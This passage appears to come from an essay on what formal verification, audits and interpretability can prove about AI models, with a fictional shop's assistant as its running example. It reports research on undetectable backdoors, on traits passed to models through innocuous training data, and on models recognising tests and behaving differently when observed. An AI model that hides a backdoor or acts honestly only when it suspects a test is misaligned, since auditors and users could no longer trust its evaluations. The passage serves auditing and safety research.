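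Each of these networks contains 300 ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Fixing which units pass their numbers on leaves only linear arithmetic, which standard software handles quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex saves work by leaving each unit's state open for as long as possible, and in the experiments many units turned out not to matter.

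Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark that turns logic puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a statement that is either true (1) or false (0), and the output reaches 1 only if the statements satisfy all the rules of the puzzle. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 1 would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

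This result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier. Modern verifiers save time by calculating limits on each layer's values instead of exact values. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and difference, and the next adds the two results. The output is always 2*x*₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. The simplest method limits the sum and the difference separately, each to between −2 and 2, and adding those limits gives an output range of −4 to 4.

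With those limits, the verifier couldn't prove that the output stays below 3, although it does. It would have to return "unknown", which is safe but unhelpful. Better methods track how the values depend on each other, or split the inputs into smaller regions and check each one. The number of regions can grow exponentially, so the worst case is still hard.

### The largest networks in verification

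The table shows some of the networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Network | Parameters | Claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | reworded versions of a sentence get the same label |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | the advice is right for a range of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | tiny changes to a picture don't change its label |
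| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | tiny changes to a picture don't change its label |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | changes to some or all pixels of a picture don't change its label |

The table lists the problems the organisers set, and the tools don't solve all of them. In the 2025 round, the best tool settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Most claims about images also concern a single picture, so a proof for one photograph doesn't cover another.

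The largest language model with a comparable result is probably GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, believe they are the first to verify a model of this size from input to output. Their proof covers tiny changes to the numbers that represent each token, typically 3% to 7% of the smallest distance between two tokens, so it doesn't cover replacing a single word. It also relies on estimating some errors from samples, and they doubled those estimates for safety. For a version with 355 million parameters, they certified 41% of cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

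The example model is more than 500 times as large as GPT-2 or VGG16. Memory is one obstacle, because most verifiers need the weights and many intermediate values to fit on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the weights over two processors, which cut the peak memory use of some networks by 34% to 39%. But they found that for the most thorough kind of verification, the extra values stored for each unit take more memory than the weights.

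More memory wouldn't help the shop write down what it wants to prove. For the collision networks, *ψ* is a comparison of a few numbers. For "never reveals one customer's data to another", the shop would have to define mathematically which replies reveal data. A reply that contains another customer's address clearly does, but it's less clear whether "Someone in your street bought the same lamp" does, and the answer may depend on how many people live in the street.

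Some rules about text are precise enough to check. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier for language models, which *Veriphi* (2026) describes as systematically exploring the text a model can generate. The verifier handles rules for which, if a whole text obeys the rule, every beginning of that text does too. "Never print this card number" is such a rule, because nothing later in a reply can undo printing the number. But even a complete check of the replies to one prompt would not cover any other prompt.

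The shop could more realistically seek a proof for a small part of its system. One set of problems in the competition uses classifiers that detect when a user is asking whether the chatbot is a machine, because EU law requires chatbots to answer that question honestly. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in a region of those numbers that contains many rewordings. The shop's declaration could include a field for a similar proof about its filter for abusive messages. The proof would cover only the small classifier, so an abusive message with unusual wording could still get through if the language model placed it outside the region.

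Exact claims about much larger models are possible when they concern structure instead of behaviour. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a tool for proving that two programs for running a model carry out equivalent calculations. The tool took 11 seconds for the smallest model tested and just under six minutes for one with 12 billion parameters. If the shop used different server software from the developer, such a proof could support the claim that the developer's test results still apply, though it wouldn't show whether those results were good.

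### Recording a proof in a declaration

A field for a proof needs an exact statement of the claim. The competition's standard language, VNN-LIB, shows how much work this takes. According to Ladner and colleagues, its first version had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read the files, and these programs accepted slightly different input. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made programs for reading it. The declaration could include a hash of the VNN-LIB file next to the weights hash, so that nobody could later attach the proof to an easier claim.

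The field also has to include the hardware and numerical precision. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a rule on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. The 2026 competition therefore checks every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. It gives points for a counterexample that misses breaking the rule by up to 0.0001, but doesn't accept it as evidence against another tool's proof. A proof about the shop's 16-bit weights might not hold for a server that rounds them to 8 bits.

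Verifiers can have bugs too. The organisers include problems with hidden counterexamples, so a claimed proof for one of them exposes an error in the tool. They eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. An auditor should want the same, because the developer could then use any verifier and the auditor would have to trust only the checker.

### Rice's theorem and finite networks

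Rice's theorem (1953) states that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People sometimes cite it as a reason why no one can verify what an AI system will do. The proof depends on programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory.

A language model with fixed weights, fixed precision and a maximum input length isn't such a program, because it performs a limited number of calculations for each token and accepts a limited number of inputs. If the example model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁰⁹⁶⁰ full-length inputs. In principle, a computer could try every input and settle any precise claim about the replies. In practice there are far too many to try. By comparison, the observable universe contains only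 about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, which better methods can reduce, at least for some networks and some claims.

The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every program. Programmers regularly prove properties of particular programs, often because they wrote those programs with a proof in mind.

Rice's theorem becomes more relevant when a model can use tools. The software firm's system can write a program, run it and store the results, so a claim about everything the system might do includes claims about arbitrary programs. Real computers have limited memory, so the theorem still doesn't strictly apply, but they have so many possible states that the limit makes no practical difference. The firm could make the problem easier by limiting how long the programs run and what they can access.

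### Equal declarations, different behaviour

Suppose two developers publish declarations that are identical except for the weights hash. Both models have 70 billion parameters, were trained on the same data with the same amount of compute, and score 0.80 on MMLU. They could still disagree on up to 40% of the 14,042 questions, or about 5,600, because each model gets 20% wrong and they may miss none of the same questions.

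D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the underlying problem underspecification. A training procedure and a test score don't determine a single model, because many different models fit the same data about equally well. Something as minor as the random starting weights can affect which one a developer gets. Two such models may score equally well on the developer's test but perform differently when customers use slang or write in another language. Recording the random seed would help someone repeat the training, but the auditor couldn't tell from the seed which model handles slang better.

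Training data can also affect behaviour in ways that a description of the data doesn't reveal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a "teacher" model received an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continued lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The researchers fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The student sometimes expressed a fondness for cats anyway, and not only when asked for its favourite animal.

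Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in an open model with 7 billion parameters. Another group later found it in one with 4 billion. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it trains small added layers instead of all the weights. The paper examines open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the explanation is right, the effect may be less of a concern for models whose developers train all the weights.

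In either case, an auditor could read every line of the student's training data and find nothing about cats. A dataset entry such as "number sequences, written by a model" would be accurate but leave out what mattered. The declaration should also give the model that wrote the data, its system prompt and the fine-tuning method, so that the auditor would at least know to compare the student's behaviour with the teacher's.

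A developer can also hide behaviour on purpose with a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no practical test of its answers will detect, and that for some types of model even full access to the weights and training data doesn't reveal it. A "no backdoors" field can therefore depend entirely on trust in whoever trained the model.

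The result doesn't mean that every backdoor is impossible to find, and the version in which even an auditor with the weights can't find one applies to particular training methods, not to large language models in general. An auditor may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a later paper on this by Goldwasser and other colleagues. If such methods became practical for large models, a declaration could record that the developer had applied one. This would be easier to check than the absence of a backdoor because it is a fact about how the developer made the files.

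### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that above a certain level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their AI systems are safe, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. Its reasoning is that critical infrastructure already has to meet strict safety standards, and AI systems may soon be at least as critical.

The approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification within that world model. A declaration could contain all three as files. Audit software could then check the proof, even if no one understood how the AI system worked.

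The shop's staff assistant shows where this could succeed. The shop wants to guarantee that refunds on any order never total more than $200. Proving that the language model will never request more than that is not feasible. But every refund passes through the payment server, where a few dozen lines of ordinary code can add up the refunds for each order and reject any request that would exceed the limit. A programmer could prove that this code works for every possible request, so the guarantee would hold even if an attacker controlled the model completely.

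The claim about customer data can be partly proved the same way. If the order-lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, the assistant can't reveal another customer's order, because it never receives one. The shop would have to extend the proof to anything else that could bring data into the conversation, such as the assistant's memory. The proof wouldn't cover personal data the model memorised during training, so the shop would still need tests for that.

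Sceptics object that many important harms can't be written as a specification. "No harmful medical advice" is much harder to specify than "no refund above $200", because whether advice is harmful depends on the patient, and doctors may disagree. A proof also holds only within its world model. If a shop's world model assumes that only employees can log in, the proof doesn't cover an intruder with a stolen password. For a system that advises governments or carries out research, the world model would have to describe a large part of human society, and nobody knows how to write one that is both accurate and simple enough for proofs.

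Another objection, that proofs take too much expert work, has become weaker. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the leading language models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in writing formal proofs. Their mistakes do little harm because a proof checker rejects any proof that is wrong. Two researchers at Stony Brook University also had Claude Code write a verifier over two months, and it took second place among 13 tools in the 2026 competition. The work still requires access to the best models and a lot of computing power.

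Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make specifications easier to write, and a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow limits that ordinary software can enforce, such as how much money a system can spend, which files it can open and which servers it can contact. These limits guard against much of the damage that the shop's assistants or the software firm's system could do, but staff would need a person's help with a legitimate refund of $300. The limits do little to prevent harm that a model causes through its words alone, since the shop can't block replies without losing the assistant.

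### Goals, dispositions and interpretability

"The assistant does not try to deceive customers" is harder to put in a field than a limit on refunds. The word "try" refers to a purpose, and there is no agreed way to define a model's purpose in terms of its weights or its output. The same false statement about delivery times might be a mistake or an attempt to close a sale.

Tests can narrow the possibilities. A tester could set up a thousand conversations in which a lie would help the assistant finish its task, and count the lies. A field can hold that count. But a model that is honest in general and a model that is honest only when it suspects a test could both score zero, and measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that current models are quite good at spotting tests. An auditor would need evidence from inside the model to distinguish the two.

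Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a model do. Li and colleagues cite a study that trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the internal values of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, like the example model. The probe could detect from these values whether the model was processing a test. In other studies they cite, researchers weakened or strengthened the internal signal for test recognition and found that the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

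An auditor with the weights could use this method on the shop's model. If the assistant told no lies in a thousand normal tests but told 40 lies when the auditor suppressed the signal, the first result would be poor evidence of honesty. The declaration could record both counts, along with the layer, the strength of the change and the data used to find the signal. The counts would again be measurements under stated conditions. An outside auditor can't take these measurements on a closed model unless the developer provides access to its internal values.

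A more ambitious field would describe a mechanism, such as "this part of the model detects repeated names". Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads (components that select which earlier tokens to draw on) in GPT-2, numbered 0.1 and 0.10, that detect when a word occurs twice. To test how robust such findings are, Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name and checked whether each head attended to the right word, both in the original sentences and after tiny changes to the numbers that represent the words.

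| Size of the change | Head 0.10 | Head 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 60 sentences | 36 of 60 |
| 0.0005 | certified for 100% | certified for 1.7% |
| 0.001 | certified for 95% | certified for none |
| 0.002 | certified for none | certified for none |

A declaration based on the original finding would have described the two heads identically, although one description is much more reliable than the other. A missing certificate means that nobody has shown the description to hold beyond the exact sentences tested. It doesn't prove that the head would fail, since the method calculates cautious limits. The researchers could certify both heads together for only one of the 60 sentences.

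Detecting repeated words is also far simpler than deceiving a customer. A model may well use many components for deception, and different ones in different situations, so finding and disabling one wouldn't rule out others. For now, an interpretability field should name the component or probe, the inputs on which researchers tested it and, if measured, the range over which the finding holds. A statement that the model has no intention to deceive belongs in a signed opinion that names the person who reached it and links to the tests and probes behind it.
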